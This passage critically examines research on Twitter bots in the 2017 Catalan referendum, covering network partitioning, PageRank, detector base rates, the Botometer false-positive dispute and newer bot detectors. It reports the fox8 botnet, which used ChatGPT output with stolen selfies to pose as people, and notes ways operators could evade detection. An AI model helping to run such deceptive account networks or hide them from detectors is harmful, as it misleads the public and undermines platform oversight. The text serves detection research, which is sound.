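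Take six accounts. Ana, Ben and Carla are all linked to one another, and so are Dani, Eva and Finn. The only link between the two trios is the one from Carla to Dani. The Fiedler vector then gives these values:

| Ana | Ben | Carla | Dani | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

Accounts with positive numbers go into one group and accounts with negative numbers into the other. The division breaks only the link between Carla and Dani, whose numbers are closest to zero because each has a contact on the other side.

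In the Catalan core, this produced two groups of about 6,300 accounts each. Bots made up 18 per cent of group 1 and 12 per cent of group 2, or roughly 1,130 and 760 accounts. In both groups, most interactions were between humans, and the next most common were from bots to humans.

Sorting accounts by plus and minus always gives two groups, however many camps the discussion has, yet Stella and colleagues later treat the existence of only two groups as a finding. They compared the division with random ones and found that it scored better on modularity, a measure of how many links fall inside groups compared with what chance would produce. But almost any sensible division beats a random one. The core also had few links to spare. Connecting 12,000 accounts at all takes 11,999 links, and this network had 16,000, so there would have been many places to split it by cutting only a few. A stronger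 check would have tried three, four or five groups, or run the same procedure on shuffled networks.

Humans in group 1 directed almost 100 times as many interactions towards bots as humans in group 2 did. Stella and colleagues suggest that bots had more influence in group 1. Another possibility is that group 1 contained a few popular accounts that the classifier had labelled as bots. González-Bailón and De Domenico note that news organisations run many of the accounts usually classified as bots. One Catalan newspaper with an automated feed could attract many retweets from its readers.

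A press release from the University of Southern California, where Ferrara worked, described the result differently. *Bots actually target and pursue individual influencers* (2018) said that influencers who supported independence "became over 100 times more likely to engage" with the bots. The study had compared totals for two groups, counting all the humans in each rather than only the influencers. It hadn't measured how likely any individual was to engage with bots, or any change over time.

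### Measuring who was central

The number of links an account receives is a crude measure of importance, because a link from a famous journalist counts the same as one from an account nobody follows. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, takes this into account. The documentation of the network software graph-tool gives the formula:

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/k(u)

PR(v) is the score of account v, and N is the number of accounts. The sum runs over every account u that links to v, and k(u) is the number of links that u sends. An account therefore gets a high score if it receives links from high-scoring accounts that link to few others. The damping factor d is usually 0.85, as it was here.

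An account's PageRank is the share of time a random walker would spend there in the long run while moving through the network from account to account. At each step, the walker follows one of the current account's outgoing links at random with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random account in the network. From an account with no outgoing links, the walker always jumps.

In a network where Ben, Carla and Dani each link to Ana, and Ben also links to Carla, the scores are 0.50 for Ana, 0.21 for Carla and 0.14 each for Ben and Dani. Apart from rounding, they add up to 1, because the walker is always at one of the accounts. The average score in a network of N accounts is therefore 1/N, which is 1/4 here.

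PageRank scores normally add up to 1 across a network, so the average for about 12,600 accounts should be close to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. Stella and colleagues report averages of 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ for humans and 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for bots, which would make the scores add up to more than 9.

The most likely explanation is a misprinted exponent. With 10⁻⁵ in place of 10⁻⁴, the scores add up to about 0.95, which is close enough to 1 given the rounding. In the original version of PageRank, the scores added up to the number of pages, according to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, but their average would then be 1, which is even further from the printed values. The software used in the study also scales its scores to a total of 1, according to its documentation, Wolfram Research's *PageRankCentrality* (2010). The same values appear in the open version and the PNAS article, so the error apparently got through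 peer review.

Whatever the exponent, humans were on average about 1.8 times as central as bots (8.1 divided by 4.6). This is what Stella and colleagues mean when they say that bots acted from the periphery.

The average can mislead, though, because most accounts in a network like this receive few links or none, while a handful of politicians, newspapers and activists receive hundreds. If nearly all of those few were labelled human, they alone could raise the human average, and the typical human might be no more central than the typical bot. Medians would have helped to settle this. The later study of the same event found that bots drew slightly more retweets than ordinary humans, while verified accounts drew far more than either.

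### Testing whether the bots chose their targets

The claim that bots aimed at influential people depends mainly on a correlation. For each human in the core, Stella and colleagues counted the links received from bots and from other humans, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. A pair of people counts as agreeing if the one who received more links from bots also received more from humans, and as disagreeing if that person received fewer from humans. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all possible pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

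The result was 0.62, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 81 per cent of pairs. The people who received the most attention from humans usually received the most from bots too.

That pattern is real, but popular people get more attention from everyone. A program that retweets whatever is popular would produce the same correlation without targeting anyone.

The same analysis produced an even higher correlation in the other direction, with humans concentrating on the best-connected bots (tau = 0.75). This doesn't imply that humans were strategically targeting bots, so the lower correlation for bots doesn't by itself show that they were strategically targeting humans.

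To test whether chance could explain the correlations, Stella and colleagues compared the core with randomised networks that had the same distribution of links. The usual way to make one is to pick two links, say from Ben to Ana and from Dani to Carla, and swap their ends, so that Ben now links to Carla and Dani to Ana. After thousands of swaps, everyone still sends and receives as many links as before, but with random partners. The correlations disappeared in the randomised networks, and they took this as support for strategic targeting.

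It is a little puzzling that the correlations disappeared. A politician who keeps 500 incoming links after the shuffle should still get many from both bots and humans, so the hubs, at least, should preserve some of the correlation. Perhaps the thousands of accounts with only one or two links outweighed them. This is hard to judge because the article gives no values for the randomised networks. Even a perfect result would show only that the links were not random, which would also be true if the bots simply followed the crowd.

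A more direct test would be to examine each hub separately. If bots send 15 per cent of all links and a politician receives 1,000 links, about 150 should come from bots. If 400 do, and politicians of similar popularity get about 150, the bots have singled out that politician.

### Following the mood

Stella and colleagues also gave each post a sentiment score, below zero for negative language and above zero for positive. Before 30 September, the average score of interactions between humans was positive. It fell sharply on 1 October, was most negative around midday, and then moved back towards neutral. Interactions from bots to humans followed the same course, but interactions from bots to bots and from humans to bots showed no clear trend.

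The timing of the negative posts fits what happened in the streets. People had written them from about 1 a.m., but they began to spread only after 7 a.m. Twitter supplied its timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind Spanish time that day. If Stella and colleagues did not convert them, 7 a.m. on their graph is 9 a.m. in Spain, about when the police charged the school in Girona. An earlier version of the article, *Bots sustain and inflate striking opposition in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018), listed three examples of negative posts, all about the police or injured demonstrators.

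A tweet can have negative sentiment without expressing hatred. "The police have broken my neighbour's arm" would get a low score, and so would an insult. A falling average therefore doesn't show that the two camps were becoming more hostile to each other, because people who disagreed about independence could have been equally upset by the violence. Stella and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from sentiment alone which side someone is on, which is why they divided the network first.

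Interactions between humans were negative on average in group 1 and positive in group 2, and interactions from bots to humans leaned the same way in each group. The researchers infer from this that bots adapted their content to their targets. But a retweet repeats the words of the person retweeted, and retweets made up about three-quarters of what bots directed at humans in the discussion as a whole. If people in group 1 wrote negative posts and bots retweeted them, the bots' average would be negative without any adaptation.

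### Reading the hashtags

The groups did not yet have political labels. To find out what each group stood for, Stella and colleagues built a network of the hashtags that appeared together in its posts, and treated the network as a rough picture of how the group associated ideas.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the core | about 6,300 | about 6,300 |
| Labelled as bots | 18% | 12% |
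| Average sentiment towards humans | Negative | Positive |
| Different hashtags | 8,451 | 7,107 |
| Links between hashtags | 29,694 | 23,644 |

The groups had 4,132 hashtags in common, about half of group 1's and nearly three-fifths of group 2's. Stella and colleagues looked among these for hashtags that were important in one group and marginal in the other. They judged a hashtag's importance by how many other hashtags it appeared with, how often, and how closely it was connected to the rest.

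In group 1, hashtags about freedom and independence appeared together with hashtags about fighting, dictatorship, police violence and shame on the Spanish government. These combinations were missing in group 2. Stella and colleagues therefore identified group 1 as Independentists, which seems safe enough. They identified group 2 by elimination, as Constitutionalists (people who defended Spain's existing constitutional order) and other non-Independentists. This second label is much weaker because the method puts every account into one of two groups, so group 2 could also include foreign journalists, interested Italians and anyone else who wasn't closely connected to the independence movement. Its positive average sentiment might therefore be weak evidence of how Spanish unionists felt.

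Only bots posted the set of hashtags centred on #sonunesbesties, Catalan for "they are beasts". This is the study's most specific evidence that bots added content of their own.

### Whether the bots repeated people or wrote their own material

The study concluded that bots mostly repeated what influential people had written. To support the automated analysis, human coders read 2,413 posts by people and bots. They confirmed that people's posts became more pessimistic in response to the violence, and found that bots mainly promoted news headlines from hubs. If the sample was random, it was large enough to estimate a percentage to within about two points.

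Stella and colleagues also conclude that the negative associations in group 1 "come exclusively from bots", and they take this as evidence that the bots meant to stir up conflict. But if the bots were repeating people, the hashtags in those posts would also have come from people.

The caption to the hashtag figure largely resolves this inconsistency. According to the caption, only bots posted the hashtags around #sonunesbesties, while both bots and humans posted the others. Humans were therefore also linking independence with dictatorship and police violence, and "exclusively" applies to only one set of hashtags. The inconsistency may come from an earlier version of the article, in which Stella and colleagues had already written that negative associations came only from bots. The PNAS version added the hand coding and the emphasis on repeated human content but left that sentence almost unchanged.

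The consistent reading is that bots mostly passed on other people's posts and may have added a small amount of inflammatory material. The article doesn't report how many posts or accounts used #sonunesbesties, so the amount is unclear. Two hashtags are linked if they appear together in even one post, so a single post with eleven hashtags creates 55 links and would look like a tight cluster on a map. The whole cluster could have come from one account posting once.

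A hashtag can also appear to come only from bots when a person invented it. A bot in the core may have retweeted someone outside it, who would then be missing from the group's data, or the classifier may have mislabelled an angry person as a bot. A Catalan speaker might well say the phrase on seeing police hit voters, and "brutes" would be a fair translation. It is insulting, but it doesn't call for violence.

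An investigator with the original posts could settle much of this in an afternoon by listing the author and time of every post that contained the hashtag, and whether it was a retweet. Fifty accounts posting the hashtag within the same minute would be good evidence of a campaign, unlike three accounts sharing one person's post.

### Intent and effect

Stella and colleagues describe the bots' behaviour as strategic and write of their "intent of bolstering conflict". Their data show which accounts interacted and what the posts contained, but not who ran the accounts or why. An opponent of independence might have run them to make the movement look extreme, or a foreign government to stir up a quarrel. But a supporter who automated some retweets to spread news of the police violence would have produced much the same pattern. Since every link from a bot to a human in the core includes a retweet,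 support is the more natural guess for most of these links.

False accounts did work for the independence side at some point. In June 2019 Twitter removed 130 accounts that it associated with the Republican Left of Catalonia, a pro-independence party. *Catalonia Twitter Takedown*, by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found that most of these accounts didn't use automation tools and that 57 of them were created on a single day in December, after the referendum. The Australian think tank ASPI counts only 2,344 tweets from all 130 accounts. That is far too few to explain the results of a study of 3.6 million posts, and many of the accounts didn't exist yet when those posts were written. But they show that a false account with a pro-independence message needn't belong to an opponent of independence.

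Very active supporters can also look like bots. In September 2017, researchers at the same group examined the first 100,000 posts with a pro-independence hashtag for DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*. The 31,629 users averaged 3.1 posts each. That is more than is typical of spontaneous discussion, but fewer than the 5 to 10 posts per user that the group had seen in campaigns run entirely by bots. Some accounts had posted hundreds of retweets and almost no original posts. The researchers couldn't tell whether these were bots or people working hard to spread a message.

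The study's title refers to exposure, which Stella and colleagues also had to infer because they had no record of what Twitter showed to whom. The press release goes further, stating that the targeted influencers did not recognise that they were dealing with bots, although nobody had asked them.

The study also did not measure whether the posts changed anyone. The earlier version had warned that bots might help violence spread from online platforms to the real world. The PNAS version dropped this warning and says that bots may influence how information spreads, a claim that is easier to defend. The clearest sequence on the day of the vote ran the other way, from police violence in the streets to a wave of negative posts about it. Three years later, González-Bailón and De Domenico wrote that they could not determine from their own data on the referendum whether contact with bots affected opinions.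 They explained that researchers would need to survey the same users repeatedly and combine their answers with the Twitter data.

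## Deciding whether an account is automated

Every Catalan result about bots depends on how a classifier, also called a detector, labelled the accounts. Researchers use classifiers because there are too many accounts to check by hand. For the same reason, nobody notices most of the classifiers' mistakes, which carry over into later calculations.

Most detectors learn from examples. Researchers start with accounts already labelled as bots or humans, describe each one with a list of numbers called features, and use a learning program to find a rule that reproduces the labels. They then apply the rule to new accounts.

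### Ten facts from a profile

The Catalan detector came from a study of the 2017 French election, *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (Ferrara, 2017), in which Ferrara had to classify more than two million accounts. Botometer, the best-known detector, had to request fresh data from Twitter for each account, and Twitter's limits would have allowed only a few thousand. Botometer also couldn't judge accounts that Twitter had already suspended. Ferrara therefore built a simpler detector from information that came with the collected posts.

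It used ten features. Five are counts: an account's posts, its followers, the accounts it follows, the posts it has liked, and the lists that include it. The other five are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the profile still has its default settings, whether location is switched on, and whether Twitter has verified the account. A method called logistic regression combines them:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

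probability of a bot = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each x is a feature, and the learning program sets b and the weights w to fit the labelled examples as well as possible. As an invented example, suppose b is −1, a default profile adds 1.5, verification subtracts 4, and no other feature counts. An unverified account with a default profile scores 0.5, which gives a probability of 62 per cent, so the detector calls it a bot. If Twitter verifies the account, the probability drops to 3 per cent.

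Ferrara trained the detector on more than 5,000 bots and 5,000 people from two existing collections. To test it, he set aside a tenth of the examples, trained on the rest, and repeated this until he had tested on every tenth. Logistic regression labelled 92 per cent of accounts correctly. A more complex method reached 93 per cent, but logistic regression was more than ten times faster than nearly all the alternatives.

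Stella and colleagues, including Ferrara, used this approach in their study of Catalonia. One of their main findings was that people were 1.8 times as central as bots, but some of that gap may come from the detector itself. Ferrara included followers and lists as features because bots usually have fewer followers and human users are often considered more influential. He also treated verified accounts as certainly human. A detector that uses popularity as a sign that an account is human will tend to classify popular accounts as human.

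### Botometer's thousand features

Botometer began in May 2014 as BotOrNot, a free service from Indiana University. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that uses more than a thousand features. A user enters an account's name, and the service fetches the account's recent activity and contacts. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), the features cover the content and sentiment of the posts, their timing, and the structure of the account's network. Botometer gives one score for accounts that post in English and another, for any language, that ignores the wording.

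Botometer feeds the features to a random forest, which combines the classifications of many decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account has more than 100 followers and, if so, whether it posts at night. Each path through the questions ends in a classification. Each tree is trained on a random part of the examples and features. Later versions of Botometer train separate classifiers for several types of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, and combine the results.

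The result is a score from 0 to 1, which the website shows on a scale from 0 to 5. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, the score is based on the assumption that about half of all accounts are bots. If the score is accurate under that assumption, an account with 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of being a bot where half of all accounts are bots, but only about a 41 per cent chance where 15 per cent are. Botometer also offers a second number, which is based on the 15 per cent assumption.

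Anyone counting bots must also choose a threshold score for classifying an account as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found one published study that used a threshold of 0.43 and another that used 0.76.

### How the share of bots changes a detector's precision

Three numbers describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bots that it flags. Specificity is the share of real people that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

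The Catalan detector had a sensitivity of 99 per cent, a specificity of 88 per cent and a precision of 92 per cent on its test data. The first two numbers can carry over to a new set of accounts if the bots and people there resemble those in the test. Precision can't, because it also depends on how many bots there are to find:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

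Here p is the share of bots among all the accounts. The three reported numbers fit together only if p was about 0.58, so the detector earned its 92 per cent on test data with more bots than people. The best-known estimate for Twitter as a whole was 9 to 15 per cent. This is what the same detector would do with 10,000 accounts:

| Share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
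| 58% | 5,742 | 504 | 92% |
| 15% | 1,485 | 1,020 | 59% |
| 9% | 891 | 1,092 | 45% |

In the last row most of the "bots" are people, although the detector has become no worse at recognising either.

The calculation also works backwards. The share of accounts a detector flags is made up of real bots and false alarms, so anyone who knows its error rates can estimate the true share of bots:

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

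In Catalonia the detector flagged about a third of the 523,000 users, or roughly 174,000 accounts. The estimated share of bots is therefore p = (0.333 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.88 − 1), or about 0.25, which gives roughly 128,000 bots. About 47,000 of the flagged accounts, a little over a quarter, would be people.

This estimate depends heavily on the specificity of 88 per cent, which came from older collections of accounts. If the detector correctly classified only 80 per cent of the people in the Catalan debate as human, the true share of bots would be 17 per cent, and half the flagged accounts would be people. At 70 per cent, the true share would be 5 per cent. Below about 67 per cent, all the accounts flagged in the study could be false alarms.

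The correction matters most in the core network, because the findings about targeting depend on it. The detector flagged about 15 per cent of the accounts there. By the same formula, only 3 or 4 per cent of the core would be bots, and about three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be people. In group 2 the detector flagged 12 per cent, which is the share it would flag with a specificity of 88 per cent if the group contained no bots, so the published error rates don't establish that group 2 contained any. The accounts in the core were unusual, however, and the detector's error rates there may have been lower or higher than the published ones.

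### Why mislabelled people make bots look human

Stella and colleagues found that bots and people posted at similar hours and focused on the same hubs, but both patterns would also appear if people had been mislabelled as bots.

Suppose that a hundred bots together write ten posts an hour, day and night, while a hundred people together write two an hour at 4 a.m. and twenty at 9 p.m. If 73 of a hundred flagged accounts are bots and 27 are people, the flagged accounts together write about 8 posts an hour at 4 a.m. and 13 at 9 p.m. The group posts less at night only because it includes people. Real bots may well post less at night too, but we can't tell from a group this mixed.

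If most flagged accounts in the core are people, the correlation of 0.62 between the attention hubs get from "bots" and from humans also largely compares people with other people, who would naturally favour the same hubs.

### The dispute over false alarms

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that were easy to identify as human or automated, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots that mostly announced themselves as bots. They also used a labelled collection from Botometer's developers. They requested a score for each account every day for three months in 2019 and got usable results for 4,134 accounts.

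They first used AUC to measure how well the scores separated bots from people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 overall, but it was 0.93 when the people were American politicians and only 0.77 when they were German politicians.

AUC doesn't depend on the share of bots, so a detector can have a high AUC but poor precision. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore adjusted the mix of accounts to 15 per cent bots and applied the threshold of 0.76. Botometer found only a fifth of the bots, and 41 per cent of the accounts it flagged were people. That means it flagged only about one person in forty. Even a low false-positive rate leads to poor precision when people greatly outnumber bots and the detector misses most of the bots.

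Over the three months, the scores of 27 per cent of the self-announced bots also crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once. A study that collected its scores a week later could therefore have counted different accounts as bots.

An earlier study had found that bots made up 9.9 per cent of the followers of German parties in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8 per cent. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only once, which was enough for a near-maximum score. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

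They concluded that the best guess for the number of bots among these followers was zero, but a sample of 109 can't establish that. If 3 per cent of the 270,572 flagged accounts, or about 8,000, had been bots, there would still have been nearly a 4 per cent chance of finding none in the sample.

Gallwitz and Kreil's second check is harder to rebut. They drew 132 accounts from a study of vaccine posts, whose researchers had shared their list of nearly 198,000 "bots". Eleven of the accounts no longer existed. Of the other 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors, academics and health organisations. The remaining five used some automation but were not involved in spreading criticism of vaccines. Even if those five and all eleven missing accounts were counted as bots, the precision would be only 12 per cent.

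Gallwitz and Kreil also object that a researcher who expects many bots can find them by lowering the threshold. Leaving the threshold unchanged doesn't help, because the detector's training data builds in an assumption about the share of bots, which is what the researcher is trying to measure.

The labelled collections also have faults. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, asked how detectors could achieve nearly perfect scores on such a difficult problem. They trained very small decision trees on the standard collections. On one from 2017, checking whether an account had posted the word "earthquake" was alone enough to separate bots from people with 98 per cent accuracy.

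A bot detector can score well on some datasets by learning how the researchers collected and labelled the accounts. In one collection, the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had looked for users posting about earthquakes. In another, an account's creation date was a useful clue because the researchers had caught mostly new spam accounts. In a third, Twitter verification was a useful clue because the researchers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

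Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on all but one of the collections and tested them on the one left out. For six of the ten, the average of sensitivity and specificity was between 52 and 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The better results mostly came from collections that overlapped with the training data or that the same research group had assembled.

This matters for the Catalan study because Ferrara had trained the original detector on a collection associated with Botometer and another from Cresci's group, apparently the one with the earthquakes. The detector didn't use the text of posts, so it couldn't have relied on the word itself. But Hays and colleagues found a second question that separated the same accounts almost as well. The figures of 99 and 88 per cent may therefore overstate how well the detector works on a debate in Catalonia.

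The developers of detectors have replied at length. Cresci and colleagues, who include Botometer's Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, make several objections:

- The accounts of politicians and other public figures, which critics often use as tests, don't represent ordinary users.
- Gallwitz and Kreil counted some accounts as human that Botometer's definition treats as bots, such as feeds that post news headlines automatically.
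- They condemned a whole field after examining one detector, although many newer methods look for groups of similar accounts.
- Hays and colleagues compared tiny classifiers fitted to a single collection with detectors meant for general use, which is unfair to the latter.

The second objection has some merit, but it doesn't explain the 116 vaccine "bots" that showed no sign of automation. The last objection mostly doesn't apply, because Hays and colleagues explicitly don't recommend their small decision trees as detectors. They used the trees to show that the collections were too easy to classify. Cresci and colleagues themselves warn against detectors that exploit how the data was collected, and accept that many new detectors still train on obsolete accounts.

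Botometer's developers replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that some of the German politicians it had flagged might really have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 and found automation in one case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The developers also released a new version, which reached an AUC of 0.99 in tests, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it works better, but given what Hays and colleagues found, a score of 0.99 on labelled collections is little evidence of how well it would work on a new debate.

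Stella and colleagues acknowledge that every detector depends on its training data. They say they checked random samples of the Catalan labels by hand but don't report how many were wrong.

Botometer's critics have the better evidence about its precision. Many published studies count bots using unchecked scores, and those counts deserve little confidence. But this doesn't mean that social bots hardly exist. In 2022 Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot, and two years later American investigators exposed the RT bot farm.

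Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, like Cresci and colleagues, advise researchers to check a sample of a detector's labels by hand. Checking a hundred randomly chosen flagged accounts is enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points, provided the checkers can recognise bots.

### The botnet that ChatGPT gave away

That condition became harder to meet in 2023. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used to begin its refusals. An operator who posted the model's answers without reading them would eventually post a refusal.

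The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three-quarters seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the group fox8.

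The accounts promoted cryptocurrency and copied news articles, and many posted stolen selfies. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. On average they had 74 followers and a believable mixture of original posts, replies and retweets. In 1,205 tweets they revealed that they were automated, and 81 per cent of these tweets were refusals to write something harmful. A request for a cheerful comment rarely produces a refusal, so the 81 per cent figure doesn't mean that most of their posts were harmful.

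Botometer rated nearly all the accounts as human, and at the usual threshold its sensitivity was close to zero. Yang and Menczer, who both worked at the institute that runs Botometer, note that it was trained before ChatGPT existed. They also say that even experts who looked at these accounts one at a time couldn't easily tell whether they were automated. This makes hand-checking a less reliable standard, but it does little to defend the older Botometer studies, because the accounts they labeled "bots" date from before such models were available.

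They next tried two programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. GPTZero gave nearly every fox8 post a probability close to zero, even the ones that mentioned being an AI language model. OpenAI's classifier did better. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the 1,140 bots from 1,140 people. This gave an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with 1 as the best possible.)

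They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41 per cent). When they examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many belonged to people who had written only one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen", which the classifier scored highly. The base-rate problem had recurred, and the shortness of tweets made it worse.

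This search found the fox8 accounts because their operator was careless. Filtering out one phrase would have hidden them from it, and a model without safeguards wouldn't have produced the refusals. The accounts also followed and replied to one another far more than chance would explain, a pattern that detectors of coordinated groups can use.

### Detectors that use neighbours and language models

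Newer detectors try to use more of what is known about an account. A graph neural network starts with features like Botometer's, then adds those of the accounts it is linked to:

new features of A = f(W₀ × features of A + W₁ × average features of A's neighbours)

W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights that the network learns from labelled examples, and f is a simple fixed function. After one round, the numbers for each account include information about its neighbours, and after two, about its neighbours' neighbours as well. An ordinary classifier then uses these numbers to label the account. Some versions learn separate weights for different kinds of link, because following a suspicious account is weaker evidence than being followed by fifty of them.

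Such a network could detect that an unremarkable fox8 account had a dozen equally unremarkable followers with the same focus on cryptocurrency. It works less well if the bots are connected mostly to real people, which an operator can easily arrange by having the bots follow thousands of users.

Other detectors use language models to analyse an account's text. Researchers can train a model on labelled accounts to identify wording associated with bots. They can also use a model to measure how predictable a text is, since models tend to produce more predictable wording than people do. Programs that detect AI-written text often rely on this measure, but a tweet gives them few words to analyse.

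Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combine several of these ideas to find bots that use language models. Their detector, published in April 2026, works in four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-2, turns the text of the profile into a list of numbers.
2. The detector writes down the account's activity as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string like a computer file. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one, so the compressed size shows how regular the behaviour is.
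3. Two programs estimate how likely it is that a model wrote each post, and the detector summarises their scores for the account.
4. A neural network combines all this with the numerical facts from the profile and decides between bot and human.

They tested the detector on two collections of accounts. One contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and the 1,140 people Yang and Menczer had compared them with. The other, BotSim-24, has 1,000 people and 1,906 bots from a simulation. For each collection, they trained the detector on 60 per cent of the accounts, tuned it on 20 per cent and tested it on the rest.

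| Detector | Method | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, behaviour and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL | Graph neural network | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotRGCN, best of three versions | Graph neural network | 97.4% | 69.2% |
| LMBot | Language model taught with graph data | 89.7% | 48.5% |

TRACE-Bot's scores on fox8 correspond to 7 mistakes among 456 accounts, with 3 bots missed and 4 people flagged as bots. Given its specificity of about 98 per cent, 91 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be bots in a population with 15 per cent such bots, but only 36 per cent would be in a population with 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real share, though in 2023 Yang and Menczer thought such bots were still rare.

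Wang and colleagues removed parts of TRACE-Bot to see how much each contributed, and the results raise a more serious doubt about what it has learned. With only the profile data, the detector was as accurate as the complete version on fox8 (98.5 per cent) and more accurate on BotSim-24 (99.0 against 97.5 per cent). With only the posts, accuracy fell to 82 per cent on fox8 and about 80 per cent on BotSim-24. With only the string of activity, it fell to 88 and 55 per cent. The parts meant to recognise a language model's writing and behaviour therefore did not measurably improve on the accuracy of the profile data alone.

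Profiles may not give away language-model bots in general. The fox8 accounts belonged to one botnet whose biographies kept mentioning cryptocurrency. The human accounts came from older studies, gathered years before ChatGPT, so any difference between profiles of the two periods would also help to separate the groups. The detector may have learned these differences rather than signs of automation. A better test would be to train it on fox8 and try it on a different botnet.

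Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only with English-language Twitter data and haven't thoroughly tested the detector on older, scripted bots. An operator who wrote better biographies for the bots might also evade it.

### What outsiders can still collect

Any such test needs data on new accounts, which has been hard to obtain since Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. Yang and Menczer warned at the time that it might become impossible to repeat their study or find another botnet the same way.

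Botometer depended on the same access. From September 2020 to June 2023, it answered about 251 million queries about 99 million accounts, according to Elmas. Most came from programs checking long lists. Individual users were still checking about 520 accounts a day in June 2023, but none by early July. The service returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies only past scores, so it can't assess accounts that were created or changed hands since then.

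Some research is still possible with old data. Elmas combined Botometer's records with a public archive that holds about 1 per cent of all tweets up to January 2023. When he looked up the accounts in August 2026, X had suspended 22 per cent of those that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 13 per cent of all checked accounts. The difference remained after he allowed for Botometer's score, so the people checking seem to have noticed something that the score didn't capture. Suspension doesn't prove automation, though, and people who suspect an account may also report it.

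Researchers in Europe can request newer data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study risks to the EU, such as election manipulation. The law lists inauthentic and automated use of a platform among the possible sources of those risks. In principle, a request could therefore cover sign-in records, but a platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, partly for failing to give researchers the required access to public data.

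## Finding accounts that act together

The operator of the fox8 botnet made each account look fairly ordinary, but all 1,140 accounts promoted the same three websites, which made them look connected. Investigators increasingly look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, instead of judging accounts one at a time.

Many operations are also only partly automated. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers turned to detecting groups of accounts. A campaign may combine bots with accounts that employees run by hand, and even a perfect bot detector would miss the employees' accounts.

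GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* describes Russian agents who played very different characters. Some of them still pasted similar messages during the #OscarsSoWhite debate. Each account revealed little by itself, but the repeated messages connected them. Twitter may have missed such connections when it released the accounts of one Iranian campaign as five separate data sets, although accounts in different sets had posted the same messages.

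### Building a similarity network

An investigator first chooses a trace, which is a recorded action that unrelated people would seldom have in common. Examples are retweeting the same posts, linking to the same pages, using the same hashtags in the same order, posting the same text, or posting in the same seconds. The investigator then measures how much each pair of accounts overlaps, links the pairs whose overlap is too large to be explained by chance, and examines the clusters these links form.

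The result is a similarity network, which links accounts that behaved alike even if they never had any contact. The interaction network in the Catalan study instead linked two accounts when one had contacted the other. An operator can easily stop bots from retweeting one another, but the bots still have to promote what they were built to promote.

The Jaccard index, a simple measure of overlap between two accounts, divides the number of items both shared by the number of different items they shared in total. Suppose Ana and Ben each shared 20 posts, and 18 of them were the same. Together they shared 22 different posts, so their overlap is 18/22, or 0.82. Carla and Dani also shared 20 posts each but had only 2 in common, so their overlap is 2/38, or 0.05.

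Ana and Ben look suspicious, but it matters which posts they shared. If all 18 were the most popular posts of the week, thousands of people may have shared them. Researchers often allow for this by giving rare items more weight:

weight of a post = ln(N/n)

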